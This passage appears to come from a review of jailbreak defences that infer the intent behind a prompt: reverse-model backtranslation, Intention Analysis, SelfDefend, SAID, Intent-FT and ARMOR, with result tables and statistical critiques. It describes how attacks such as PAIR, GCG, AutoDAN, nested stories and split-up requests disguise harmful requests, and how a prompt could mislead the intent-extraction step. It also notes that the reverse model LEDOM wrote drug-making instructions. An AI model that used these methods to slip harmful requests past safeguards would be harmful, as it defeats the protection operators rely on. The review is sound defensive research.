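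Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, saw something similar when they trained a small reverse model to recover prompts from single answers. The model recovered many prompts almost exactly and a smaller group loosely, so its scores had two peaks. In one example, they sampled seven guesses from an answer about competitors' prices, and all seven were questions about pricing strategies. Further samples from the same model mostly reworded the same guess.

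The illustration above is hard to relate to the actual experiment because Yerram and colleagues never state N. If the thresholds are counts, as in their algorithm, N must be at least 7 for a threshold of 6 to have any effect. Their slides instead describe the threshold as a fraction of the guesses.

### What the tests found

Yerram and colleagues tested the second stage only on harmful prompts that the GPT-3.5 filter had already passed. Without the second stage, the false negative rate on these prompts is therefore 100% by construction. They used four sets:

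- **Human-labelled harmful prompts.** Of the 100 JailbreakBench examples, a majority of three annotators had marked 43 as harmful, and the filter passed 11 of these.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** The attacks in JailbreakBench supplied 1,037 prompts with answers. GPT-4 judged 472 harmful, and the filter passed 72 of these.
- **Hard harmless questions.** GPT-4 wrote questions that are safe but invite alarming words in the answer, such as a request for a political cartoon about gun violence.
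- **Easy harmless questions.** These came from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

| Auxiliary model | Threshold | Missed, human-labelled | Missed, jailbreak | Blocked, hard harmless | Blocked, easy harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward, pretrained | 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 17% | 2% |
| Forward, pretrained | 4 | 36.4% | 55.6% | 12% | 0% |
| Forward, pretrained | 6 | 45.5% | 70.8% | 6% | 0% |
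| Backward, pretrained | 2 | 18.2% | 52.8% | 0% | 8% |
| Backward, pretrained | 4 | 27.3% | 65.3% | 0% | 2% |
| Backward, pretrained | 6 | 27.3% | 69.4% | 0% | 2% |
| Forward, instruction-tuned | 2 | 54.5% | 55.6% | 3% | 0% |
| Forward, instruction-tuned | 4 | 63.6% | 72.2% | 1% | 0% |
| Forward, instruction-tuned | 6 | 63.6% | 81.9% | 1% | 0% |
| Backward, instruction-tuned | 2 | 18.2% | 59.7% | 0% | 8% |
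| Backward, instruction-tuned | 4 | 18.2% | 70.8% | 0% | 4% |
| Backward, instruction-tuned | 6 | 27.3% | 79.2% | 0% | 2% |

Yerram and colleagues favour the pretrained backward model. They report that it cut the false negative rate by more than 70% on the human-labelled set and by around 35% on the jailbreak set, with negligible effect on false positives. These figures correspond to a threshold of 4. About two thirds of the jailbreak prompts that got past the filter therefore also got past the second stage.

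The results look better when measured over the whole system. The filter alone missed 72 of the 472 jailbreak prompts, or 15%. Adding the pretrained backward model at a threshold of 4 reduces this to 47, or 10%, and adding the pretrained forward model at a threshold of 2 reduces it to 26, or 5.5%.

The choice between those two settings depends on how much an operator minds false positives and which harmless users it expects. At a threshold of 2, switching from the backward to the forward pretrained model catches about 17 more jailbreak prompts in every hundred, but also blocks 17 more hard harmless questions in every hundred. If the service gets equal numbers of each and the two mistakes are equally harmful, the models perform equally well. A service for journalists or historians gets many sensitive questions and few attacks, so the backward model would suit it better.

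The ranking reverses for everyday questions. The forward model at a threshold of 2 and the backward model at a threshold of 4 each blocked 2% of the easy questions, but the forward model missed 26 jailbreak prompts and the backward model missed 47. At a threshold of 2, the backward model blocked 8% of the easy questions, which is not a negligible false positive rate. Oddly, it blocked none of the hard ones, and Yerram and colleagues don't explain why.

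Instruction tuning didn't clearly help either model. It made the forward model much more lenient. At a threshold of 2, the tuned model blocked 3% of the hard questions instead of 17%, but it missed 6 of the 11 human-labelled prompts instead of none. Tuning mostly made the backward model miss more jailbreak prompts.

All these comparisons use small samples. Missing 3 of 11 prompts is a 27% miss rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 61%. The stated set sizes also don't quite match the percentages. The paper gives the jailbreak set as 72 prompts in one place and 68 in another, and the percentages fit 72. It describes 48 hard questions and 49 easy ones, but a rate of exactly 1% needs about 100 questions, and the rates for the easy set fit 50. These problems don't change the general picture, but they are a reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

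The labels are uncertain too. The jailbreak set consists only of cases that GPT-4 labelled harmful and the GPT-3.5 filter passed as safe. On the human-labelled examples, GPT-4 wrongly marked 19% of the harmless cases as harmful. Some of the 72 "missed attacks" may therefore be harmless prompts that the filter was right to pass.

Yerram and colleagues report that the second stage lowered the false negative rate in every setting. This was to be expected, because the system blocks everything the filter blocks and sometimes more. A more useful test would compare the vote, at the same false positive rate, with another second check such as backtranslation, a single guess or an output filter on the same drafts. They did not run this comparison. They left out perplexity filtering and SmoothLLM because the GPT-3.5 filter already did better on these attacks.

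### LEDOM and later reverse models

Yin, Cheng and colleagues publicly released LEDOM, a reverse model that researchers outside Google can now use to try the idea. It has versions of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens. They trained forward models on the same data for comparison. LEDOM can write questions from answers. When given a short calculation showing that three eggs a day makes 21 a week, it wrote a word problem about a cat that eats eggs.

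LEDOM learned more slowly than its forward counterpart and ended with a higher training loss. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 39% on a trivia test, compared with 57% for the forward model. Yin, Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a word is usually easier to predict from the words before it than from the words after it. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), however, cites studies in which models trained on reversed text learned as fast as forward ones. A screening model needs enough knowledge to recognise what a technical answer is for, though it doesn't need to be good at trivia.

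The same paper reports that LEDOM produced detailed drug-making instructions from an input that a forward model's safeguards would normally catch, because existing safety training does not carry over to backward generation. An operator using such a model as a screen should keep its output away from users. This gap may be useful for screening, since a model that hasn't learned to refuse will presumably write out a harmful question for the filter to check.

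The reverse model in *PTP* is much smaller, at 0.6 billion parameters. Suhail and colleagues trained it on reversed text generated by the model whose prompts they wanted to recover, then on 400 real prompts. It reproduced 65% of 100 test prompts word for word. When it was given answers from Llama-2-7B, whose text it had not been trained on, exact matches fell to 17%, but the average similarity in meaning between recovered and original prompts fell only from 86 to 84 out of 100. The small drop in similarity is encouraging for an operator who wants one screening model to cover several target models.

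For screening, however, the defence works only if the guessed prompt keeps the purpose of the original without its disguise. Exact recovery would fail, because the filter would receive the same disguised prompt it had already passed. In the same tests, a conventional model trained to map answers to prompts scored 89 for similarity in meaning, slightly above the reverse model. Training on reversed text may therefore matter less for screening than the exact-match results suggest.

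None of these later projects tested its reverse model as a screen for harmful prompts. LEDOM was mainly used to choose between candidate answers to mathematics problems, and Nando Tezoh and colleagues worked with factual questions. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) propose tracing harmful outputs back to the inputs that caused them, but their method uses the model's gradients instead of reversed text. They tested it only on a tiny model trained on children's stories. The best version recovered 22.5% of the hidden words, compared with 20.9% for a model without the special training.

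*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, the most closely related model with a real safety test. LLaDA-Guard learns to reconstruct a text given its safety class, so it must account for the whole text and not only the most telling words. It had the best average rank on seven safety benchmarks not used in its training, ahead of conventional classifiers built on stronger models. But it reconstructs the text under review rather than guessing the question behind an answer, so its success provides little evidence about the voting method.

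## Asking a model to state the request in plain words

A language model can also state what the user wants after reading only the prompt. The three designs below can run on existing models without further training. In Intention Analysis, the target model states the user's intent, then takes it into account when answering. SelfDefend has an auxiliary model check the prompt while the target model writes its answer. SAID reduces the prompt to one or more short intents and runs a refusal test on each.

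### Intention Analysis

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, argue that a disguise draws the model's attention to the invented scenario and away from the harmful question inside it. Their defence adds a turn to the conversation. For a user's prompt S and a target model M,

I = M(a, S)

R = M(a, S, I, b)

The first instruction, a, asks the model to identify the essential intention of the prompt, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, without answering it yet. The model's reply is I. The second instruction, b, asks the model to answer the prompt with this intention in mind while keeping to its own safety restrictions, which produces R, the response the user sees. The target model still sees the whole jailbreak prompt when it writes R, so the defense works only if the stated intention influences the response more than the disguise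 does.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 against four or five attacks each. The table compares Intention Analysis with a direct check, in which the model judges whether the prompt is harmful. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over an older OpenAI model's answers.

| Target model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, direct check | Attack success, Intention Analysis | Answers preferred, no defence | Answers preferred, Intention Analysis |
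| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.6% | 2.9% | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 42.8% | 1.1% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| MPT-30B | 70.0% | 17.8% | 8.3% | 72.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.8% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 80.3% | 76.6% |

(The published averages for the direct check on MPT and DeepSeek divide four results by five. The figures above correct this.)

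Part of the effect could come from the safety reminder in the second instruction. But a reminder without any statement of intent left attack success on Vicuna-7B at 48.0%, so the reminder can't explain the result by itself.

The attack success rates are probably somewhat too low. For every attack except DAN, Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases, as backtranslation does, so a harmful answer containing a listed word such as "illegal" would count as a refusal. A model that has just discussed whether a request is legal may well use such a word even when it complies.

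Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't significantly reduce helpfulness. This seems fair for the Vicuna models, but Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-67B each lost eight or nine points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 0.6 to 1.5 points on the models tested, so the loss seems to be mostly in open-ended answers.

They also tried a version that saves a model call by putting both steps into a single instruction. On one set of attack prompts, attacks on Vicuna-13B succeeded 1.1% of the time with either one turn or two. Attacks on ChatGLM-6B, a weaker model, succeeded 39.0% of the time with one turn and 6.1% with two.

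### SelfDefend

*SelfDefend* separates the model that checks from the model that answers. *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* proposed the idea in February 2024 and reported manual checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) then built and evaluated the full system in *SelfDefend*.

The system sends the user's prompt to the target model and the auxiliary model at the same time, and holds back the target model's draft answer. If the auxiliary model outputs "No", meaning it detected nothing harmful, the system releases the draft. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that identifies the harmful part. Because "No" is short, the check usually finishes before the target model does and adds almost no delay.

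Naming the harmful part of a request helps an honest user who set off the check by accident. It also gives an attacker the kind of feedback that backtranslation's fixed refusal message doesn't give.

Wang, Wu and colleagues wrote two instructions for the auxiliary model. The direct instruction is to quote any part of the prompt that might break the model's safety policies. The intent instruction is to summarize in one sentence what the user really wants and then give a verdict on that summary, and it includes two worked examples. They expected the intent instruction to do better when an attack splits the request into harmless-looking pieces, since there may be no harmful passage to quote.

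They first tested the design with the same model in both roles, using versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from January 2024, and later fine-tuned small auxiliary models for the job. The harmless prompts were 805 ordinary instructions.

| Model in both roles | Instruction | Attack success, mean of ten attacks | Attack success, split-up requests | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
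| GPT-3.5 | No defence | 65.5% | 78% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 59.8% | 78% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Intent | 23.6% | 71% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | No defence | 31.5% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 5.0% | 4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4 | Intent | 9.4% | 13% | 0.5% |

Asking GPT-3.5 to state the intent first helped a lot. The direct instruction was nearly useless on that model and also flagged more harmless prompts. GPT-4 could find the harmful part without stating the intent first, and it missed fewer attacks with the direct instruction, but it flagged about six times as many harmless prompts as with the intent instruction. An operator with mostly honest users might reasonably prefer the intent instruction even on GPT-4.

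The intent instruction was meant to catch attacks that split up a request, yet GPT-3.5 still missed most of them, and GPT-4 did better with the direct instruction. Whether the auxiliary model could piece the request together seems to have mattered more than how it was asked.

### How SAID works

*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a stated intent with a refusal test. The target model performs every step, in separate calls.

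1. If the prompt is longer than 500 tokens, the system splits it into segments. Otherwise it keeps the prompt whole.
2. The target model reads each segment and writes a short statement of the user's core goal. This gives a set of intents, s₁ … sₖ.
3. The system puts a short fixed prefix in front of each intent and sends the result to the target model, which writes a response of at most 100 tokens.
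4. The system searches each response for refusal phrases typical of that model.
5. If the model has refused any of the intents, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the target model answers the original prompt.

As with backtranslation, a harmless user whose prompt passes the test gets the target model's normal answer. The refusal test never includes the original prompt, so role-play or reply instructions in that prompt can affect the result only through the extracted intent.

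The extraction instruction tells the model to ignore background stories, examples, formatting tricks and indirect phrasing, and to state the prompt's goal without answering the prompt. Unlike the instruction in Intention Analysis, it doesn't mention safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept it neutral because a hint that the prompt may be harmful can make a model refuse harmless requests.

Splitting the text into segments is meant for attacks that scatter the harmful goal through a long text. A summary of the whole text might describe only the surrounding story and omit the goal. Summarizing each segment separately should make that omission less likely, because each summary has less text to cover.

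The prefix makes the refusal test more sensitive. A separate language model wrote 50 candidates, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose one for each target model using held-out prompts. For a candidate π, let A_safe(π) be the share of harmful prompts that the target model refuses when π comes first, and A_benign(π) the share of harmless prompts that it still answers usefully. The chosen prefix is

π* = arg max A_safe(π) over the candidates, subject to A_benign(π) ≥ τ

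where τ is the lowest acceptable share of useful answers. Without this condition, the best candidate could be one that makes the model refuse everything.

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones were everyday instructions. Plain requests make sense here because the prefix will only ever precede a plainly worded intent.

In a comparison on Guanaco, an open model, the prefix "Can I" did well both at getting harmful requests refused and at keeping answers to harmless ones useful. A longer prefix that asked for an explanation led to far fewer refusals of harmful requests, and an irrelevant remark about the user's mood led to fewer useful answers to harmless ones. "Can I" may work because it turns a command into a question about permission, though the experiment didn't test this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that prefixes which greatly changed the model's output probabilities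 had less predictable effects on safety.

### False alarms from the any-intent rule

SAID blocks a prompt if the target model refuses even one intent. This makes more sense than a majority vote when an attack is hidden in one part of a long text, because one segment can be harmful even if the other four are harmless. The voting method of Yerram and colleagues differs because all its guesses concern the same answer.

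The cost is that each extra intent is another chance of a false alarm. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless intent with probability p, and the errors are independent, a harmless prompt with k intents is blocked with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 5, this is 4.9%.

| Intents in the prompt | Harmless prompts blocked if p = 1% | Harmless prompts blocked if p = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
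| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 45.6% |

If each 500-token segment yields one intent, a prompt of about 2,500 tokens yields five intents and one of about 10,000 tokens yields twenty. People who paste in contracts, articles or code therefore face a higher rate, while someone asking a short question faces only the basic rate p.

Errors within one document are unlikely to be independent. For example, a crime novel may trigger several refusals, while a tax form may trigger none. The block rate would be p if the errors always occurred together and k times p if they never did. When p is small, the formula gives a figure close to k times p.

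*SelfDefend* reports the only related measurement. With fine-tuned auxiliary models, the direct check flagged 3.2% of harmless prompts and the intent check flagged 0.4%. When Wang, Wu and colleagues blocked every prompt that either check flagged, they blocked 3.4% of the harmless ones, slightly below the 3.6% expected if the two checks' errors were independent.

Under the same assumption, an operator using five intents needs p to be about 0.2% to block no more than 1% of harmless prompts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' prompt set is too small to confirm such a low rate. It has 300 harmless prompts, divided between choosing the prefix and testing it. Even if the model answered all 300 usefully, the true error rate could be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level.

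The condition on τ doesn't solve this problem, because it limits errors on single prompts. An operator with many long prompts could instead choose the prefix by running the whole procedure on typical long documents, or set a stricter τ.

### SAID's results

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested SAID on four open models released in 2023, using six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, nested stories (DeepInception), prompts refined by a language model (SAP30), and an attack on the markers that structure a chat (SIJ). A GPT-based judge rated the harm in each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of answers to 800 ordinary prompts, also out of 5.

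| Target model | Harm, no defence | Harm, Intention Analysis | Harm, SAID | Quality, no defence | Quality, Intention Analysis | Quality, SAID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 3.842 | 3.334 | 3.758 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.063 | 2.410 | 3.997 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.27 | 3.662 | 3.278 | 3.389 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.007 | 3.612 | 3.974 |

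SAID brought the average harm close to the minimum on every model except Guanaco. Apart from Intention Analysis, the best alternative on both Vicuna-7B and Guanaco was SafeDecoding, which averaged 1.58 and 1.62 respectively. SafeDecoding changes the probabilities of the target model's next tokens, so it needs more access to the model than SAID does. On Llama-2, paraphrasing averaged 1.08, which leaves little for SAID to improve.

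A few answers can be very harmful even when the average score is near 1. SAID averaged 1.16 against PAIR on Vicuna-7B. If the test had 50 prompts, as the spacing of the published scores suggests, two answers rated 5 and 48 rated 1 would give this average.

The weakest result was 1.94, for nested stories on Guanaco. In an ablation, Chen, Zhang and colleagues added SAID's parts one at a time, and the results help to explain why. Extracting the intent alone lowered the harm from SAP30 and SIJ, but it was much less effective against nested stories, where the goal is spread over a long text. Splitting the prompt helped with nested stories, and adding the prefix lowered the scores further. They didn't compare the any-intent rule with another way of combining the tests, so how much the rule contributes is unknown.

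The quality scores allow a rough estimate of false alarms, since SAID can lower the quality of an answer only by refusing. If a refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, the drop in average helpfulness implies that SAID refused about 3% of the ordinary prompts on Llama-2, 5% on Vicuna-7B and 15% on Guanaco. A rate of 15% would be too high for most services. Most of the prompts were probably short, so these rates are weak evidence about the risk for long documents.

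SAID's main advantage over Intention Analysis is answer quality. On Llama-2 the two were almost equally safe, but quality was 3.997 with SAID and 2.410 with Intention Analysis. A plausible cause of the lower score is that Intention Analysis mentions safety in its extraction step. Quality was even lower, at 2.076, with another defence that asked Llama-2 to check its own answers for harm. In the AutoDefense experiments, too, the smallest Llama-2 model blocked many harmless answers when asked to judge them.

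However, Zhang and colleagues found no loss of quality with the same method and Llama-2 model. GPT-4 picked Llama-2's answers 57.5% of the time without the defence and 57.6% with it. The two teams used different prompts and judges, but that hardly explains such a large gap between their results. They may also have implemented the method differently. The quality advantage on Llama-2 is therefore less certain than it looks in the table, while the smaller advantage on the Vicuna models is more believable.

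### Can the prompt mislead the model that reads it?

The main objection to all these methods is that the model stating the intent has to read the attacker's own words, a weakness Yin, Chen and colleagues call interpretive fragility. A prompt that can get a model to answer a harmful request may also get it to describe that request as harmless.

Wang, Wu and colleagues reply that a model is harder to fool when it is checking a prompt than when it is answering one. For the median attack, GPT-4 answered eight times as many prompts as it failed to flag when checking them with the direct instruction. For GPT-3.5 with the intent instruction, the ratio was 2.3. But with the direct instruction, GPT-3.5 was fooled more often when checking than when answering on most attacks, so the advantage depends on both the model and the instruction.

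Their results also show that the two roles can fail together. Of 100 PAIR prompts, GPT-4 answered 33 as the target model and missed 21 as the checker with the intent instruction. If these failures were unrelated, about 7 prompts would get past both, but 18 did. The checker missed more than half of the prompts the target answered but only 3 of the other 67. Some of the 18 may have been harmless, because PAIR can soften a request as it rewords it and the scoring only looked for refusal phrases. Even so, using the same model in both roles seems to give less protection than the separate error rates imply. A different auxiliary model might miss different prompts.

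GPT-3.5 showed no such overlap on harmful requests in Bengali. It answered 39.3% of them and, as a checker, missed 52.0%. If the two failures were independent, 20.4% of the requests would get past both, and the measured rate was 20.3%.

The first of Zhang and colleagues' two replies is that models are good at recognising intent, with success rates near 100% on Vicuna-13B, MPT-30B and DeepSeek-67B. Those rates count any response that began with the opening words the instruction prescribed, though the researchers report that such responses did go on to identify the intent correctly. Recognising the intent isn't always enough, since MPT-30B still gave harmful answers to about 19% of one set of attack prompts.

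Their second reply is that the method tolerates mistakes. When they replaced the stated intents with a blank marker or random tokens, attack success stayed below 10%, far lower than without the defence. They say this is because the format of the conversation makes the model more cautious, whatever the stated intent.

This is reassuring about random errors, but it suggests that much of the protection doesn't come from recovering the request. The experiment also didn't include the dangerous case, in which an attacker produces a fluent statement that the request is innocent rather than a blank or a string of noise.

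Later tests support the objection in part. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, ran Intention Analysis on two models from 2024, with 300 harmful requests per attack. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | Qwen-2.5-14B, one turn | Qwen-2.5-14B, two turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG (appended string) | 4.7% | 1.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
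| PAIR (rewording) | 19.7% | 5.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| AutoDAN (long readable prompt) | 18.3% | 9.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| GPTFuzz (role-play templates) | 15.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| RADICAL (harmful and harmless requests mixed) | 12.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 13.3% |

The method worked well against appended strings but much less well against long scenarios and mixed requests. Zhang and colleagues had measured 0% for AutoDAN on Llama-3-8B. The newer tests used a trained classifier instead of a phrase list, which probably explains part of the difference.

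Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to instructions in the prompt that override the request for an analysis. In one two-turn example, the model stated the intent correctly in the first turn but then wrote the harmful text in the same turn, before refusing in the second. An operator can stop this leak by never showing the first turn to the user.

The paper's own method, SENTINEL, looks for passages in the prompt that match the answer as the target model writes it, so it doesn't depend on a model's description of the intent. It cut AutoDAN's success rate to 0.3% on both models. This fits the earlier evidence that a hidden request can often be identified from the answer.

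SAID is less exposed than Intention Analysis in one respect, because the jailbreak prompt is absent when the model decides whether to refuse. But if instructions in the prompt take over the extraction step and produce an innocent-sounding intent, SAID can still miss the attack, and the target model then answers the original, still-disguised prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAID inherits the target model's weaknesses in this way. They tested only fixed attacks and left attacks designed to mislead the extraction step to future work.

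No study directly compares these methods on newer hosted models. Hong and colleagues included backtranslation among their nine defences, but not Intention Analysis, SelfDefend or SAID.

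## Training a screening model to state intent before it judges

The methods in the previous section ask an existing model for the user's intent and depend on its ability to identify disguised requests. A developer can instead fine-tune the model (train it further) on disguised prompts, each paired with the plain request it hides. The model learns to write out the intent before it judges the prompt or answers it.

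For a prompt x with intent i and label y (harmful or safe), label-only training minimises −log p(y | x). Intent-first training minimises

−log p(i | x) − log p(y | x, i)

When deployed, the model bases its label on the intent it has just written, without being given the correct one, so a mistake in the intent can carry over to the label.

It isn't obvious that stating the intent first should help. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, points out that a model writes its reasoning from the prompt alone, so the reasoning can make the right verdict easier to compute but adds no information about it. The intents in the training data do add information, because whoever wrote them had understood the prompt or already knew the plain request.

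### Making the training data

Each harmful example needs a disguised prompt and the plain request behind it. Developers get these pairs in three ways:

- They start from a plain request and have a language model disguise it, so they know the correct intent from the outset.
- They collect existing jailbreak prompts and have a strong model state the request behind each one, which gives more realistic disguises but less certain intents.
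- They pay people to read difficult prompts and write down what the user wants.

A stronger model, the teacher, often writes an explanation that leads from the prompt to its intent. The teacher has the correct answer but must write as if it had worked the answer out. The explanations therefore reach the right conclusion, but they may make the disguise look easier to see through than it is.

Harmless prompts need intents too. Otherwise the model could learn that a refusal always follows a statement of intent.

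### Intent-FT

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) fine-tunes the target model itself. Its method, Intent-FT, uses only 100 pairs of disguised and plain requests from the public WildJailbreak collection, plus 500 harmless prompts. For each pair, a teacher model explains how the disguised prompt leads to the plain request and then writes a safe reply. For each harmless prompt, the teacher briefly describes what the user wants before the normal answer.

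Yeo and colleagues left any label of "harmful" or "safe" out of the intent statements because a wrong label at this stage could lead directly to a wrong refusal. In use, the system adds a marker after every prompt so that the model begins its reply with an intent statement.

Tests of the method used 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. As in most of the backtranslation tests, only a harm rating of 10 out of 10 counted as a successful attack. PAIR and the attack with an optimised string could both query the defended model.

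| Attack | Target model | No defence | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 98% | 32% | 19% |
| PAIR | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 100% | 89% | 22% |
| PAIR | GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 96% | 60% | 40% |
| Template with optimised string | Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 92% | 17% | 7% |
| Template with optimised string | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 94% | 92% | 49% |
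| Template with optimised string | GPT-4.1-mini | 63% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Nested stories | Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Nested stories | Qwen-2.5-7B | 63% | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Nested stories | GPT-4.1-mini | 86% | 69% | 0% | 0% |

Intent-FT did much better than asking for the intent without training, especially on Qwen. Even there, the optimised string got the top rating for 49% of requests, and the average rating over all requests was 7.5, so the attacks counted as failures still averaged about 5. The optimiser also needed a new objective, because its usual one doesn't work when every reply opens with an intent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker attack.

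The comparison with ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of stating intents, because that training also lacked disguised prompts. A model trained to refuse 100 disguised prompts without stating intent might have improved too. Yeo and colleagues came closer to a fair test when they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful examples, with and without intents. The version with intents resisted PAIR better and refused fewer harmless prompts. However, they describe the version without intents as similar to their earlier safety fine-tuning, so its training data may not have included the disguised prompts either.

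In a different experiment, Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had already succeeded against the untrained models and added the intents that the trained models had written for them. Attack success fell substantially on Llama and almost to zero on GPT-4.1-mini, but less on Qwen. This is better evidence about the effect of the statement itself, because the models answering the prompts had received no training. Still, any added text might disrupt a fixed attack, and Intention Analysis kept much of its effect even when random tokens replaced the intent. A control with irrelevant text would have helped test this possibility.

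The method seems to need very little data. With 500 harmless examples and no harmful ones, Llama remained easy to attack, but 60 harmful examples were enough for most of the protection. The loss in ability was small. Llama's scores fell by 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions and 2.2 on school mathematics, while Qwen's did not fall on either.

### ARMOR

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, also train the target model, but have it identify the disguise before it states the intent. They reason that a disguise is easier to undo if the model knows how the attacker made it. The operator's instructions to the model include a library of disguise strategies, with a name and definition for each, and a written safety policy. The model then works through four steps:

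1. It names the strategy the prompt uses, if any.
2. It works out the core intent with that strategy in mind.
3. It checks the intent against the safety policy.
4. It answers or refuses.

Zhao and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 examples. To make the 15,000 harmful ones, they had Mixtral-8x7B disguise known harmful requests with randomly chosen strategies and had o3-mini name the strategy and intent behind existing jailbreak prompts. Another 10,000 are harmless prompts, labelled with the strategy "no strategy used" and the prompt itself as the intent. The remaining 25,000 teach general helpfulness. During training, the researchers randomly removed unrelated strategies from the library so that the model would learn to consult it instead of memorising it.

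Each step has a known right answer, so the steps could also be trained separately. The model wrote four candidate answers for a step, GPT-4o scored them against the correct strategy, intent or label, and further training made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones.

ARMOR started from Qwen2.5-7B and cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo from 96% to 4% and that of Adversarial Reasoning from 98% to 8%. Both attacks search for prompts that work on the particular model under test. Each attack was tested on 50 requests, so the remaining successes were two for AutoDAN-Turbo and four for Adversarial Reasoning. Against STAR-1, another model trained to reason about safety, the attacks succeeded 44% and 88% of the time, but STAR-1 was trained on only about 1,000 examples, so the gap is weak evidence of the value of ARMOR's steps.

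The tests with parts removed are more informative. They show how often each version complied with harmful prompts:

| Version | PAIR prompts | WildJailbreak prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 15.6% | 78.4% |
| Same, with library and policy in its instructions | 8.4% | 43.4% |
| ARMOR trained without the strategy step | 13.1% | 5.2% |
| ARMOR used without the library | 2.0% | 8.4% |
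| Full ARMOR | 1.6% | 0.3% |

On the PAIR prompts, the version that stated the intent without first naming the disguise was hardly better than the original model, so most of the improvement seems to have come from naming the disguise. On WildJailbreak, most of the improvement remained without that step. Both test sets resemble the training data, which included prompts from WildJailbreak and different PAIR prompts. Zhao and colleagues did not train a version on the same prompts without reasoning steps, so their results don't show how much the prompts alone contributed.

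An operator who learns of a new disguise can add it to the library the same day, without retraining the model. On four attacks that the default library doesn't cover, ARMOR complied with 1.7% to 20.1% of prompts when it had no library. The default library reduced this to 1.0% or less, and adding descriptions of the four attacks reduced it to zero.

### Classifiers trained on human-written intents

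In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained separate classifiers and compared versions with and without intents more carefully. Their dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 prompts from a public safety collection. They chose prompts to which three small classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so nearly all are hard cases. For each prompt they read, six students wrote a one-sentence intent and labelled the prompt harmful or safe. They were asked to describe the user's goal and leave out the disguise. The median intent is 11 words long.

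The students' labels differed from the collection's original labels for 27.5% of the prompts. The students also disagreed with each other fairly often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

Ferrao and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts the classifier catches, FP is the number of harmless prompts it flags, and FN is the number of harmful prompts it misses. A perfect classifier scores 1.

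| Training method | Version without the intent signal | F1 | Version with it | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Label only | 0.668 | Intent, then label | 0.750 |
| Imitating a teacher's reasoning | Reasoning, then label | 0.811 | Reasoning, human intent, then label | 0.822 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward for a correct label | 0.818 | Reward for a correct label and a faithful intent | 0.836 |

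(The fine-tuning scores come from different test sets, so only the differences within a row are comparable.)

In the reinforcement learning row, both versions write their reasoning and an intent before the label, and a wrong label earns no reward. In the second version, a judge model also compares the intent with the human one, and a poor match cuts the reward to a tenth. Because both versions state an intent, this row measures only the benefit of checking it. The score of 0.836 was the best in the study, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.815 and the best existing safety classifier at 0.809.

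A fourth method trained the fine-tuned classifier to prefer human intents to its own mistaken ones. The published version scored 0.812, up from 0.792, but it was the best of ten runs on validation data. The ten runs averaged 0.795, a gain of only 0.003.

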